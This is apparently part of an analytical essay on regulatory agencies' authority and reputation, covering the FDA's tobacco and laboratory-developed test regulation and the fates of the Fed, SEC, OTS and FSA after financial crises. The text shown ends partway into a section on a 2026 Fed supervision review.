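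The larger remit brought the FDA much more work. Tobacco Reporter's *GAO Finds FDA Holding 130K Tobacco Applications to End 2025* (2026) reports more than 26.6 million applications from 2018 through 2025. The FDA completed about 26.5 million, but nearly 132,000 were still unresolved at the end of 2025 and had been waiting an average of 1,266 days. The law sets a 180-day target for the scientific part of a new product's review. GAO found that the FDA's records could not consistently show whether it was meeting that target.

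Courts have limited the agency as well. In 2012 an appeals court struck down its first set of graphic warnings for cigarette packs. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but tobacco companies sued again and were still winning postponements in December 2022, as *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lower court's ruling that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements for flavoured e-cigarettes.

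The FDA's results in the lower courts remained mixed. In November 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that had rejected Kessler's rule, upheld the FDA's refusal of three applications for flavoured products (Curley, *4th Circ. Won't Undo FDA Denial Of Flavored Vape Sales*, 2026). The same month, the agency withdrew its refusals of 280 products from another company, Charlie's Holdings. The company said officials had cited a Fifth Circuit decision, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Rescinds MDOs for 280 Charlie’s Holdings Products* (2026). The withdrawal reopened the applications but did not authorize any sales.

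The FDA also proposed to make its enforcement discretion public by listing unauthorized products that it generally did not intend to prioritize for enforcement. Charlie's said the list would include 56 of its disposable e-cigarettes.

### Whether tobacco damaged the FDA's reputation

The argument that tobacco has hurt the FDA is based on the same problem officials saw in the 1960s. An agency known for keeping dangerous products off the market now lets companies sell addictive ones. It can upset health groups whenever it authorizes a product, and companies and adult users whenever it refuses.

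The agency's first authorization of fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, in May 2026, is the clearest example. Officials had long said that such flavours attracted children, so a company had to show that its flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reports that Glas's products did not meet this standard. Smokers who tried them were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes over three months, but the fruit flavours did not work significantly better than tobacco flavour.

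FDA officials wrote that Glas did not need to show an added benefit because young people were unlikely to use its devices, which have to be unlocked. This could be a sensible way to apply the population standard, since a product that attracts few teenagers needs less benefit for adults to justify it. But the FDA had authorized menthol e-cigarettes from Juul and NJOY after those companies showed an added benefit. Health groups and lawmakers condemned the Glas decision. The White House had been pressing Makary to authorize flavoured e-cigarettes before he resigned that month, which made it harder to believe that the FDA had changed its approach for scientific reasons alone.

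It is less clear that the damage has spread to the rest of the agency. Critics of the Glas decision may still trust the FDA to review cancer drugs. Since 2025 the agency has also lost support over vaccines, staff cuts and rapid changes of leadership. The episode also does not show that regulating tobacco was bound to cause such damage, because much of the criticism was that the FDA had departed from its own standard.

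The risk of seeming to endorse nicotine is harder to avoid, even when officials follow the law carefully. In June 2026 the FDA allowed 20 ZYN nicotine pouches to carry a claim that using them instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of several diseases. It found the claim accurate but said that people who did not use tobacco should not start using the pouches. The head of Philip Morris International's American business, which sells ZYN, welcomed the decision as "FDA-authorized evidence" of the pouches' lower risk, according to SunStar's *US FDA authorizes lower-risk claim for 20 ZYN nicotine pouches*.

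## The FDA and laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is a medical test that a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. A doctor sends the laboratory a sample of blood or tissue and gets back a result. Some tests are as routine as a pap smear, while others sequence a tumour's genes. The FDA regulates the test kits that manufacturers sell to laboratories, but it rarely applied the same rules to tests that laboratories made for themselves. Officials said they had authority over these tests but mostly chose not to use it, whereas they had spent decades denying that they had authority over cigarettes.

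The main federal overseer of laboratories is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the government's largest health insurance programs. It oversees laboratories under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that a laboratory that develops complex tests must have a director who is a licensed physician or has a doctorate in a relevant science, pass proficiency tests several times a year, and accept regular inspections. New York State also reviews many tests before laboratories can use them on patients there.

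FDA officials argue that CLIA checks how well a laboratory performs a test but not whether the test's design is sound. Their best example, in the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), is biotin, a common vitamin supplement. By comparing reports from several manufacturers, the agency discovered that high doses of biotin distorted the results of certain tests, and manufacturers redesigned them. Laboratories may have been using their own tests with the same flaw, but the FDA couldn't find out because nobody had a list of those tests.

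### Why the FDA held back

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. In practice, the agency came to exercise "enforcement discretion" over laboratory-developed tests. It generally did not enforce device requirements against laboratories, so they did not have to register their tests, report injuries or obtain FDA review. According to the FDA, this made sense at the time because most laboratories made small numbers of tests for local patients, often for rare diseases. Specialists did the work by hand, and the doctors who used the results usually worked in the same institution.

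The FDA later told a court that it had claimed authority over these tests continuously since 1977. The judge found no such claim before 1992, when the agency asserted its authority in a draft policy. Laboratories objected immediately, and the FDA assured them that it did "not intend to routinely exercise its authority". It never finalized the draft. The FDA asserted its authority again in 1996 and 1997, in rules about the chemical ingredients that laboratories bought for their tests, but still left most of the tests alone.

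This arrangement let officials step in if a test proved dangerous, without having to review thousands of others or fight with doctors and teaching hospitals. But if a bad test hurt patients, critics could ask why the agency had not prevented the harm when it said it had the power to.

### Maor's model of jurisdictional claims

In *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, the political scientist Moshe Maor (2010) tried to explain when a regulator will announce that existing law covers a new technology. He argued that a regulator is most likely to do so when its reputation is at stake, either because it receives new information about how serious the technology's harm could be, or because a rival regulator tries to formalize its own authority or fails to do so when officially required. Maor's model has no equations and does not estimate how likely such an announcement is.

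An agency's response to new evidence of harm is weak evidence that its officials care about their reputation, because officials who cared only about patients would respond too. Its response to a rival's attempt to take charge is more revealing, because that attempt doesn't make the technology more dangerous and might make it safer. An agency that rushes to claim authority at that point is probably protecting its reputation, though Wilson would say it was protecting its turf. If the agency steps in after a rival fails to act, its motive is again unclear, because the rival's inaction leaves patients at risk.

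Maor traced the events that led the FDA to claim jurisdiction over gene therapy, complex laboratory-developed diagnostic tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning. He concluded that all four cases supported his model. The FDA made these claims without new statutes. *Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, a legal analysis, describes how the agency used its existing authority to build an evolving framework for regulating cells and tissues.

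The FDA's claim of authority over cloning was the boldest of the four. The agency in effect banned human reproductive cloning without formally explaining which law allowed it to. Javitt and Hudson, in *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*, report that critics accused the FDA of ignoring administrative law and of being ill suited to judge the ethics of cloning. Javitt and Hudson still thought the agency could plausibly claim authority by treating cloning as gene therapy. If they were right, an agency can use its earlier claims as the legal argument for later ones.

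The main weakness of Maor's method is that the FDA claimed authority in every case he studied. Testing whether harm and rivalry prompt such claims would also require studying technologies that the FDA left alone. Tobacco suggests that harm and rivalry are not enough, because both were present while the FDA was disclaiming authority over cigarettes, although Maor could reasonably exclude cigarettes because they were not a new technology. The model is also rather flexible about rivals, because a rival can trigger a claim either by acting or by failing to act.

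### From the 2014 draft to the pandemic

By 2010 many laboratory-developed tests no longer resembled the ones that officials had decided to leave alone in 1976. Large companies marketed them nationwide and used complex software to interpret the results. The FDA announced that year that it was reconsidering its policy. In 2014 it published draft guidance that would have phased in regulation over nine years.

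The Theranos scandal broke while the draft was pending. The company had promised to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, mostly in its own laboratories. In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported serious doubts about the accuracy of its results. CMS inspectors found major problems at the company's California laboratory, and in July 2016 the agency said it was revoking the laboratory's certificate.

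The FDA retreated after this scandal, though Maor's model suggests it would press its claim harder. The scandal was new evidence of harm, and critics could say that the existing overseer had missed the problem for years. But in 2016 the House Appropriations Committee, which helps set the FDA's budget, told the agency to suspend work on the guidance and let Congress write a law. In January 2017 the FDA said it would not finalize the draft, to allow more public discussion and give Congress time to act. Legislative control explains this retreat better than Maor's model does. A defender of the model could reply that it predicts when an agency will announce its authority, which the FDA had already done. But then the model does little to predict whether the agency will act on its claim, which matters more to laboratories and patients.

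The pandemic then gave the FDA experience of reviewing these tests in large numbers. Its enforcement discretion had never covered tests for declared emergencies, so it expected laboratories to request emergency authorization for their COVID-19 tests. AgencyIQ's *With the new LDT final rule* reports that the agency and leaders of the Trump administration disagreed about whether authorization was necessary. The FDA made some allowances for laboratories that had rarely dealt with it before, such as letting them submit their CLIA documents instead of a full application in some circumstances.

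In August 2020 the FDA was overruled by its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In *Rescission of Guidances and Other Informal Issuances Concerning Premarket Review*, HHS declared that the FDA would not require review of any laboratory-developed test unless the FDA first issued a formal rule and took public comments. The department's lawyers also questioned whether the FDA had authority over the tests at all, on the grounds that laboratories were providing a service, not selling goods. Medical Device Network reports that many people welcomed the order, although some worried about unsafe tests. The Biden administration withdrew the order in late 2021.

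People drew different lessons from the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted both that laboratories had been pivotal in getting people tests quickly and that the pandemic had exposed problems with regulating them. FDA officials emphasized the quality of the tests, saying that many of the laboratories they spoke to did not know how to show that a test worked properly. When the FDA proposed a rule in October 2023, it cited its experience with COVID-19 tests as a reason for more oversight, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA to Address Proposed Rule to Subject Laboratory Developed Tests*. This fits Maor's model better than the Theranos episode does, because officials had new evidence about laboratories and then acted on their claim.

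Members of Congress introduced two bills that would have settled the matter. The VALID Act would have created a new system of FDA oversight for diagnostic tests, and the VITAL Act would have left laboratories' tests under CLIA. Neither passed, so the FDA went ahead without clear support or opposition from Congress. Legislators had failed to agree, which is different from deferring to the agency in Carpenter's sense.

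### The 2024 rule

The final rule of May 2024 added ten words to the FDA's definition of diagnostic products, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". Officials said this only made explicit what the law already meant. The practical change was a four-year plan to end the FDA's enforcement discretion for laboratory-developed tests.

| Time after publication | What laboratories would have to do |
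|---|---|
| 1 year | Report injuries and malfunctions, and keep complaint files |
| 2 years | Register, list and label their tests, and follow rules on research with patients |
| 3 years | Meet the remaining quality requirements for designing and making tests |
| 3½ years | Submit high-risk tests for review |
| 4 years | Submit moderate-risk tests, and any low-risk ones that need it, for review |

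Officials exempted many tests from parts of this plan. They did not intend to require review of most tests already in use, tests that New York State had approved, or certain tests that met a need no other test met. They exempted tests made and used within the military and veterans' health systems from the whole plan.

They argued that the rule was needed because patients and doctors could not tell which tests to trust. New York had told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' applications could not be approved as first submitted, because of problems such as design flaws and inadequate data. In one of the few direct comparisons with an FDA-authorized test, only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly reported every genetic variant. Critics reanalysed the data and raised the number to 8, still fewer than half. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Issues Final Rule Confirming IVDs Are Devices Under the FDC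 Act* (2024) lists other tests that the FDA said had harmed or may have harmed patients, including some that doctors used to choose cancer treatments or estimate a patient's risk of cancer.

Supporters who commented on the proposal shared these worries. A wrong result can lead a doctor to give a cancer patient a useless drug or withhold one that would work, and the patient may never learn that the test was wrong. Some supporters also wanted a "level playing field" between laboratories and the manufacturers of test kits. This was partly a commercial argument, because manufacturers already paid for FDA review while laboratories offering competing tests did not.

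Laboratories replied that they were already under strict oversight and that FDA review would deprive patients of useful tests. They had pioneered important tests, such as those for the BRCA mutations that raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A laboratory might drop a test for a rare disease if sales would never cover the cost of review. Hospitals warned in a letter, quoted by Medical Device Network, that the rule could "stifle innovative advances" in their laboratories. The FDA conceded that higher costs might raise prices and leave laboratories with less money to develop tests.

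The evidence from New York supports both sides. Qualified laboratories often submit poor tests there, which undermines the claim that CLIA is enough. But New York found the flaws without the FDA's help, which shows that another regulator could review the tests. The FDA accepted part of this argument when it exempted tests that New York had approved.

The FDA expected the rule's benefits to far exceed its costs, though it was very unsure of both. Its economic analysis, *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, estimated benefits of about $3.5 billion a year and costs of about $1.3 billion. But the benefits could be as low as $1 billion and the costs as high as $3.6 billion, so the rule might have done more economic harm than good. Most of the benefits depended on how many wrong diagnoses the rule would prevent, which is hard to estimate when nobody knows how many tests exist. The FDA calculated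 that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests from 1,181 laboratories, assuming about 67 tests per laboratory. Commenters' figures ranged from 13 to 310 per laboratory.

The same analysis fits poorly with Niskanen's theory. The FDA expected the new work to cost it about $121 million a year, with laboratory fees covering only 30 to 40 percent. Officials were therefore fighting for a duty that came without enough funding. They may have hoped Congress would make up the difference, but their previous dealings with Congress over these tests gave them little reason to expect it.

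Rivalry with CMS doesn't explain the rule either. CMS agreed with the FDA that CLIA was no substitute for FDA oversight, and was not trying to take over the work. FDA officials also gave up some of the authority they claimed by deferring to New York, and an agency that mainly wanted to keep rivals out would have given up less. Of Maor's two triggers, only new evidence of harm fits the 2024 rule, and officials who cared only about patients would also have responded to such evidence.

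The FDA hurried to finish the rule. It had received more than 6,500 comments by December 2023 and finished less than five months later. Gibbs and Mullen (2024), in *The End\*, of a Long and Winding Road*, took this as a sign of how motivated the agency was. With a presidential election in November 2024, officials had good reason to think they might not get another chance.

### American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA

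The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include the large testing companies Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued in May 2024. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, filed its own suit that August, and the courts combined the two cases. On 31 March 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas ruled that the FDA had no authority to issue the rule.

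In June 2024, a month after the first suit, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* ended this deference and required judges to determine the best reading themselves. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) describes Jordan's ruling as widely anticipated and among the first on an FDA rule since that decision.

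Jordan started with the legal definition of a device, which lists only physical objects, such as instruments, machines, implants and "in vitro reagents" (substances that laboratories use in tests). He concluded that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service that uses such objects, rather than an object itself. Similarly, an X-ray machine is a device, but a radiologist's reading of an X-ray is not. He reasoned that if a collection of tools became a device whenever a professional used them together, the FDA could regulate almost any medical procedure.

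The FDA had argued that the parts of a test work together as a system, and that the system is a device whoever makes it. This argument is stronger than the X-ray example suggests, because a radiologist doesn't design the machine, whereas a laboratory may choose the reagents, write the software and run the same test on thousands of strangers. Under Jordan's reading, a company needs FDA review if it ships a kit to laboratories, but not if it has patients' samples shipped to its own laboratory, even if the science is identical. But Congress defined a device by listing kinds of objects, and a service is hard to fit into that list.

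The history of CLIA gave Jordan another reason to reject the rule. Congress had regulated laboratories in 1967, medical devices in 1976 and laboratories again in 1988. If the 1976 law already covered laboratories' tests, he thought, the 1988 law would have been largely pointless. A 1988 House report listed the federal programs that regulated laboratories and did not mention the FDA. The agency answered that the two laws complemented each other, since CLIA dealt with how laboratories performed tests and the 1976 law with how they designed them. The biotin case shows that this distinction is real, but not that Congress intended it.

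Jordan also used the FDA's long restraint against it. Violating device law can be a crime, and on the FDA's theory, laboratories had been violating it openly for almost fifty years, protected only by a policy that the agency could revoke at any time. He found it implausible that Congress had intended this. Enforcement discretion had let officials avoid a fight with laboratories, but its long use helped defeat their claim of authority, as the agency's past conduct had in the tobacco case of 2000.

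*Loper Bright* may have mattered less than its timing suggests, because Jordan thought the statute was clear, and courts had never deferred to an agency's reading of a clear statute. The FDA also said the statute was clear, but in its own favour. Before *Loper Bright*, another judge might have found the word "device" ambiguous and accepted the FDA's reading as reasonable, but the decision removed that possibility. The laboratories also argued that Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to give the FDA such an important decision, but Jordan did not need to rule on this.

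The judge vacated the rule nationwide, not just for the groups that had sued. He refused to send it back for the FDA to revise because he saw no likelihood that the agency could fix the problem. None of the rule's deadlines had arrived yet.

### After the ruling

The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally rescinded the rule in September 2025. The officials who had hurried to finish the rule could not make their successors defend it. An appeal might have failed, but not appealing also suited the new administration, which was sceptical of regulation.

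The deadline to appeal had long passed by late 2026, so the FDA would need a new statute, or a new rule on a different legal basis, to regulate these tests generally. It still regulates the kits and ingredients that manufacturers sell. CMS and state regulators oversee laboratories, and laboratories do not have to tell the FDA which tests they offer.

The ruling may leave the FDA some room to regulate tests that several companies develop together. Jordan defined the protected services as tests that professionals develop and perform within a single laboratory, but, as Papagiannopoulos points out, he did not say what should happen when more than one organization develops a test. The FDA had complained for years that companies were calling their products laboratory-developed tests when they had not designed, made and used them in one laboratory.

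## Financial regulators after the 2008 crisis

In 2007 Congress strengthened the FDA after Vioxx, a drug the agency had approved, turned out to be dangerous. The financial crisis of 2008 is a better test of why legislators give more authority to a regulator that has failed, because several regulators failed at about the same time and legislators treated them differently. Legislators gave more authority to the American central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American securities markets. They abolished Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw American savings banks.

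| Agency | Main duties before the crisis | Failures that critics blamed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Set interest rates, lend to banks in emergencies, supervise companies that owned banks, write consumer protection rules for lenders | Reckless mortgage lending; hidden risks at large banking groups such as Citigroup |
| SEC | Enforce disclosure by companies, oversee brokers, exchanges and investment advisers, supervise five large investment banks that had volunteered for it | The collapse of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers; Bernard Madoff's fraud |
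| OTS | Supervise savings banks, known as thrifts, and the companies that owned them | The collapse of the thrifts IndyMac and Washington Mutual; the near-collapse of the insurer AIG, which owned a thrift |
| FSA | Supervise almost all British banks, insurers and investment firms, including how they treated customers | The run on the bank Northern Rock in 2007; the near-collapse of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2008 |

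### The Federal Reserve

In 1994 Congress told the Fed to prohibit unfair and deceptive mortgage lending, even by companies it did not otherwise supervise. The Fed issued no broad rules under that law until July 2008, after the market for loans to borrowers with poor credit had collapsed. The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress later singled out this delay. Because of the 1994 law, Fed officials could not plausibly say that they had lacked the power to act.

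Regulators had a better excuse for failures at the large financial companies outside the banking system. The Fed did not supervise Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off the worst of the panic, or AIG, which the Fed had to rescue the next day. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told senators in March 2009 that AIG had exploited a gap in regulation. At his confirmation hearing that December, he admitted that the Fed should also have done more about the banking groups it did supervise.

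Congress treated the two failures differently in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It moved the Fed's consumer protection work to a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). But it told the Fed to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets, and to supervise any other financial company that a new council of regulators considered a danger to the whole financial system. In emergencies, the Fed could no longer rescue a single company, as it had rescued AIG, and it needed the Treasury's approval for broader lending programs.

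The Fed could easily have emerged from the crisis with less power. In November 2009 Christopher Dodd, the chairman of the Senate banking committee, published a draft that would have given nearly all bank supervision to a single new regulator. The Obama administration wanted a stronger Fed. Bernanke argued against Dodd's plan in the press, the Fed sent Congress a paper defending its role, and the presidents of its regional banks lobbied senators. By March 2010, Dodd's bill let the Fed keep supervising the largest banking groups, and in May the Senate voted 90 to 9 to let it keep supervising small banks as well.

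### The SEC and Madoff

Madoff was a well-known New York investment manager who ran a Ponzi scheme, using newer clients' deposits to pay those who withdrew money. He confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, then investigated why the agency had missed the fraud. His main conclusion was that a proper inquiry could have exposed Madoff at any time from June 1992 (Hamilton, *SEC Inspector General Finds Madoff Enforcement Failures*, 2009). The SEC had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Inspector General Report*, 2009).

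Kotz thought the investigators' worst mistake was perhaps never checking Madoff's supposed trades with an independent third party. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* recounts that other investigators found his firm had made none of the trades it claimed for perhaps 13 of the 20 or so years the scheme reportedly lasted. A few requests to the firms supposedly on the other side of those trades could therefore have exposed him.

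Corruption does not seem to explain the failure. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* reported no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff who examined his firm. It reached the same conclusion about a former SEC assistant director who had been in a relationship with Madoff's niece. Investigators may still have deferred to Madoff because he had once chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, which would be a milder form of capture.

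Mary Schapiro, who became the SEC's chairman in January 2009, accepted that the agency had failed. Her predecessor, Christopher Cox, had been more defensive about its supervision of the investment banks. When he ended the supervision program in September 2008, he said the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation did not work. By then the five banks in the program had collapsed, found buyers or become bank holding companies supervised by the Fed.

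In Dodd-Frank, Congress gave the SEC authority over the managers of large hedge funds and over some derivatives, and strengthened its oversight of credit rating agencies. The SEC could also pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in cases that brought in more than $1 million. Oversight of many medium-sized investment advisers moved from the SEC to state regulators.

The SEC's budget grew more slowly than its duties. The agency wanted to fund itself from the fees it collected, but Congress kept control of its budget. Dodd-Frank authorized Congress to raise that budget from about $1.1 billion in 2010 to $2.25 billion in 2015, but Congress provided only about $1.5 billion that year, so the SEC had to do much of the new work with less than legislators had planned. Niskanen's theory can explain why officials wanted the fees, but Congress had far more control over the outcome than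 legislators have in his model.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, when it abolished an earlier thrift regulator after hundreds of thrifts failed. The firms it supervised paid for its work and could often switch regulators by changing their charter type. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to the OTS in 2007. Senate investigators later found that Washington Mutual alone had provided 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

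This gave OTS officials a reason to keep large firms happy, and some were too lenient. The Treasury's inspector general found that a senior OTS official had let IndyMac backdate $18 million of new capital, which made the thrift look healthier than it was. IndyMac failed about two months later. The argument that industry captured the regulator is therefore stronger for the OTS than for the SEC.

OTS officials mostly blamed the housing market and panicking depositors for the collapse of the thrifts they supervised, but they were more candid about AIG. In March 2009 the agency's acting director told senators that the OTS had been responsible for supervising the whole AIG group but had not foreseen how much risk AIG's derivatives business was building up. His testimony undermined Bernanke's claim of a gap in the rules, because the OTS had the authority and used it badly.

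In Dodd-Frank, Congress divided the work of the OTS among three agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which already supervised national banks, took over supervising federally chartered thrifts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took over supervising state-chartered thrifts, and the Fed took over supervising the companies that owned thrifts.

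Madigan, in *OTS pays the price of failure*, asked whether the OTS was a scapegoat. The suspicion is reasonable, because the OCC gained authority even though it had supervised the main banks of Citigroup and Wachovia, which also needed rescuing. But the OTS had supervised several of the most spectacular failures, and few people outside the thrift industry wanted to save it.

### Britain's Financial Services Authority

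The FSA wrote unusually frank accounts of its own mistakes. In 2008 its internal auditors published a severe review of how it had supervised Northern Rock. The FSA took longer to give a full account of RBS, which the government had to part-nationalize in October 2008, as UK Parliament's *Statement on Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) records. It at first issued only a brief statement explaining why it would not punish anyone, and published a full report in December 2011 after members of Parliament demanded one.

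In the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), its chairman, Adair Turner, accepted that the agency's approach to supervision had been flawed. The agency mostly blamed RBS's managers, who had led a £50 billion takeover of the Dutch bank ABN Amro after inadequate checks. According to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*, it also blamed international rules on how much capital and ready cash banks had to hold. MoneySavingExpert's *'Failings at the top caused RBS demise'* (2011) adds the previous government's preference for "light-touch" regulation to this list.

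Euromoney's headline, *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself*, was too harsh on the agency, which had admitted that it did not challenge RBS enough. But the FSA did benefit from placing some of the blame on international rules and elected politicians. Turner asked whether Britain should change the law so that regulators could punish bankers whose decisions ruined a bank. After the FSA was abolished, Parliament made it easier to hold senior bankers responsible.

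In April 2010 the Labour government's Financial Services Act gave the FSA a duty to protect financial stability, wider powers to demand information and more control over bankers' pay. Labour lost power in May, and in June the new Conservative-led government announced that it would abolish the agency. Since April 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has supervised the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority has overseen how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

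### How far missing powers explain the gains

An agency can often defend itself by saying that the law did not let it prevent the disaster, as the FDA did after the elixir deaths of 1937. Legislators who accept this defence have a reason to give the agency more power. The Fed is the best evidence for this explanation, because Congress took away a power the Fed had neglected and gave it authority over companies it had not been allowed to supervise. Congress made both decisions in the same statute, so a general opinion of the Fed can't explain why it lost one power and gained another.

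The Madoff case is the best evidence against the idea that a regulator's reputation drives the growth of its powers. The SEC already had the power to investigate Madoff and had received warnings, including repeated ones from one person that his returns were impossible. After ignoring these free tips, the SEC asked Congress for money to pay for tips, and Congress provided it. A defender of the idea could reply that the SEC's most important new powers covered hedge funds and derivatives, where the law had gaps. Even so, proof of the SEC's incompetence did not stop Congress from trusting it with more power.

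The SEC poses the same problem for Carpenter's account as the FDA did in 2007. Legislators enlarged the SEC's remit in 2010 even though many of its audiences, including investors, the press and its own inspector general, thought badly of it. To explain this with his theory, Carpenter would need to show that respect for the agency's legal expertise affected the legislators' decision.

### Expertise and the cost of replacement

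Legislators may keep a failed agency because nobody else knows how to do its work, or because moving its staff, records and legal duties would be expensive and disruptive. If the agency has a capable rival, its expertise would no longer protect it, but the expense and disruption of moving its duties still might.

The OTS had a capable rival in the OCC, which supervised similar institutions. The Bank of England had supervised British banks until 1998, so the government could plausibly give it that role again. The OTS and the FSA were abolished despite their expertise and the difficulty of moving it elsewhere. In contrast, nobody else was ready to take over the SEC's work on company disclosure and securities fraud. Dodd's alternative to the Fed would have required Congress to merge several regulators into a new one while the banking system was still recovering.

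The Fed had also shown some skill since the crash. In spring 2009 it led stress tests of the 19 largest banking groups, which estimated how much each would lose in a deeper recession. The regulators published the results and told ten of the groups to raise about $75 billion in total. The tests helped restore confidence in the banks, and senators who wanted to keep the Fed in charge could cite them as a recent success.

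Expertise protects an agency's staff and duties better than it protects the agency itself, because another agency can hire the same people. ExecutiveGov reports that OTS employees moved to the OCC's offices over a weekend in July 2011. The British government asked the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, to stay and help lead the transition. The Financial Conduct Authority is legally the same company as the FSA, with a new name.

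Of the explanations considered so far, whether a substitute was available best predicts which of these agencies survived. This fits Carpenter's argument that an agency's autonomy is unstable when politicians can easily replace the agency. But there are only four cases, and it is easy to find a pattern in so few when the outcomes are already known.

### Pressure to respond and the agency's part in the remedy

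After a disaster, legislators need to show voters that they have done something. A new power is easy to announce, whereas better management inside an agency is slow and hard to see. This explains why Congress and Parliament passed large reforms, but it doesn't predict what happens to a particular regulator, because abolishing an agency is at least as visible as strengthening it.

The FSA's case shows that the need to respond to a crisis can have little influence on what the response is. Two British governments responded to the same failures within a few months of each other. Labour, which had created the FSA, gave it more power, while the Conservatives, who had criticized Labour's system for years, abolished the agency. The change of government explains this reversal better than anything the FSA did between April and June 2010, which favours legislative control as the explanation for the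 agency's end.

An agency that survives the first months after a crisis can help write the reform, because its officials know the statutes and legislators need their advice on which changes would work. The Fed's campaign against Dodd's draft and the SEC's request for whistleblower payments both produced results. But Congress ignored the OTS when it argued against its own abolition, so agencies seem to gain from helping with a reform mainly when they have allies. The administration supported the Fed, and many senators had long relationships with the regional Fed banks and the small banks they supervised.

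This influence also makes it hard to tell why an agency gained power. If officials blame their failure on a lack of authority and draft a proposal for more, legislators who pass it will seem to have accepted that explanation. But they may have passed it only because they had no other detailed proposal.

### Why abolition moved powers to other regulators

Most critics thought the OTS had been too lenient. Ending its powers along with the agency would have left thrifts even less supervised, even though the government still insured their deposits. Congress also kept the thrift charter, so somebody had to supervise the firms that held one. The statute therefore gave the successor agencies "all powers, authorities, rights, and duties" attached to the functions they received. An OCC official told reporters that the mission had not changed.

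Parliament did much the same with the FSA's work, and other governments have split regulators after nuclear and oil accidents without ending regulation. In such cases, legislators object to the agency's performance but still want the work done. Abolishing the agency lets them remove leaders, change incentives or satisfy the public while keeping the rules. Abolishing the OTS helped in one respect, because large thrifts and national banks could no longer play two federal regulators against each other.

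The result would probably be different if legislators disliked the regulation itself, because they would then have no reason to move the powers to another agency. The dispute over the CFPB since 2025 is closer to this case, although the pressure to dismantle the bureau has come mainly from the president's administration.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the Fed's review of itself

The Fed soon had another visible failure. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Because 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, customers had good reason to leave quickly. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March because it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more,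 according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

The Fed was Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led a review that examined, among other things, whether supervisors had enough tools to deal with the bank's problems. When the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results in April, it blamed the bank's managers first. It also said supervisors had not understood how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had not done enough about the ones they found. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (bankregblog) highlights Barr's fourth conclusion, that a change in policy had lowered standards and made supervision less effective.

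This was a claim about missing powers, which the Fed had helped to remove. A 2018 law had reduced the requirements for medium-sized banks, and the Fed under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, had decided many of the details. According to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023), Barr now listed changes that the Fed had begun to make or should make. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reported that he was preparing to overhaul the rules for medium-sized lenders.

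American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* argued that Barr should have blamed inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases instead of the 2018 reforms. Higher rates did cause the losses on SVB's bonds. But other banks faced the same rates, and part of the supervisors' job was to notice that SVB could not withstand them.

Barr's review did not bring the Fed more authority, and Congress passed no law strengthening its supervision. In July 2023 the Fed and other regulators proposed stricter capital rules for banks with at least $100 billion in assets, but the industry fought them, and they were still unfinished when Barr left the vice chair's post in February 2025. Legislators may have felt less pressure than in 2010 because the government had guaranteed all of SVB's deposits and its customers lost nothing.

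### Michelle Bowman's review and the cuts to supervision

Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who favoured lighter regulation, called for an independent review in June 2023, as she recalled in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (2026). She became vice chair for supervision in June 2025 and commissioned one from Starling Advisory Group. She announced the review's first findings in September 2026 without releasing the full report.

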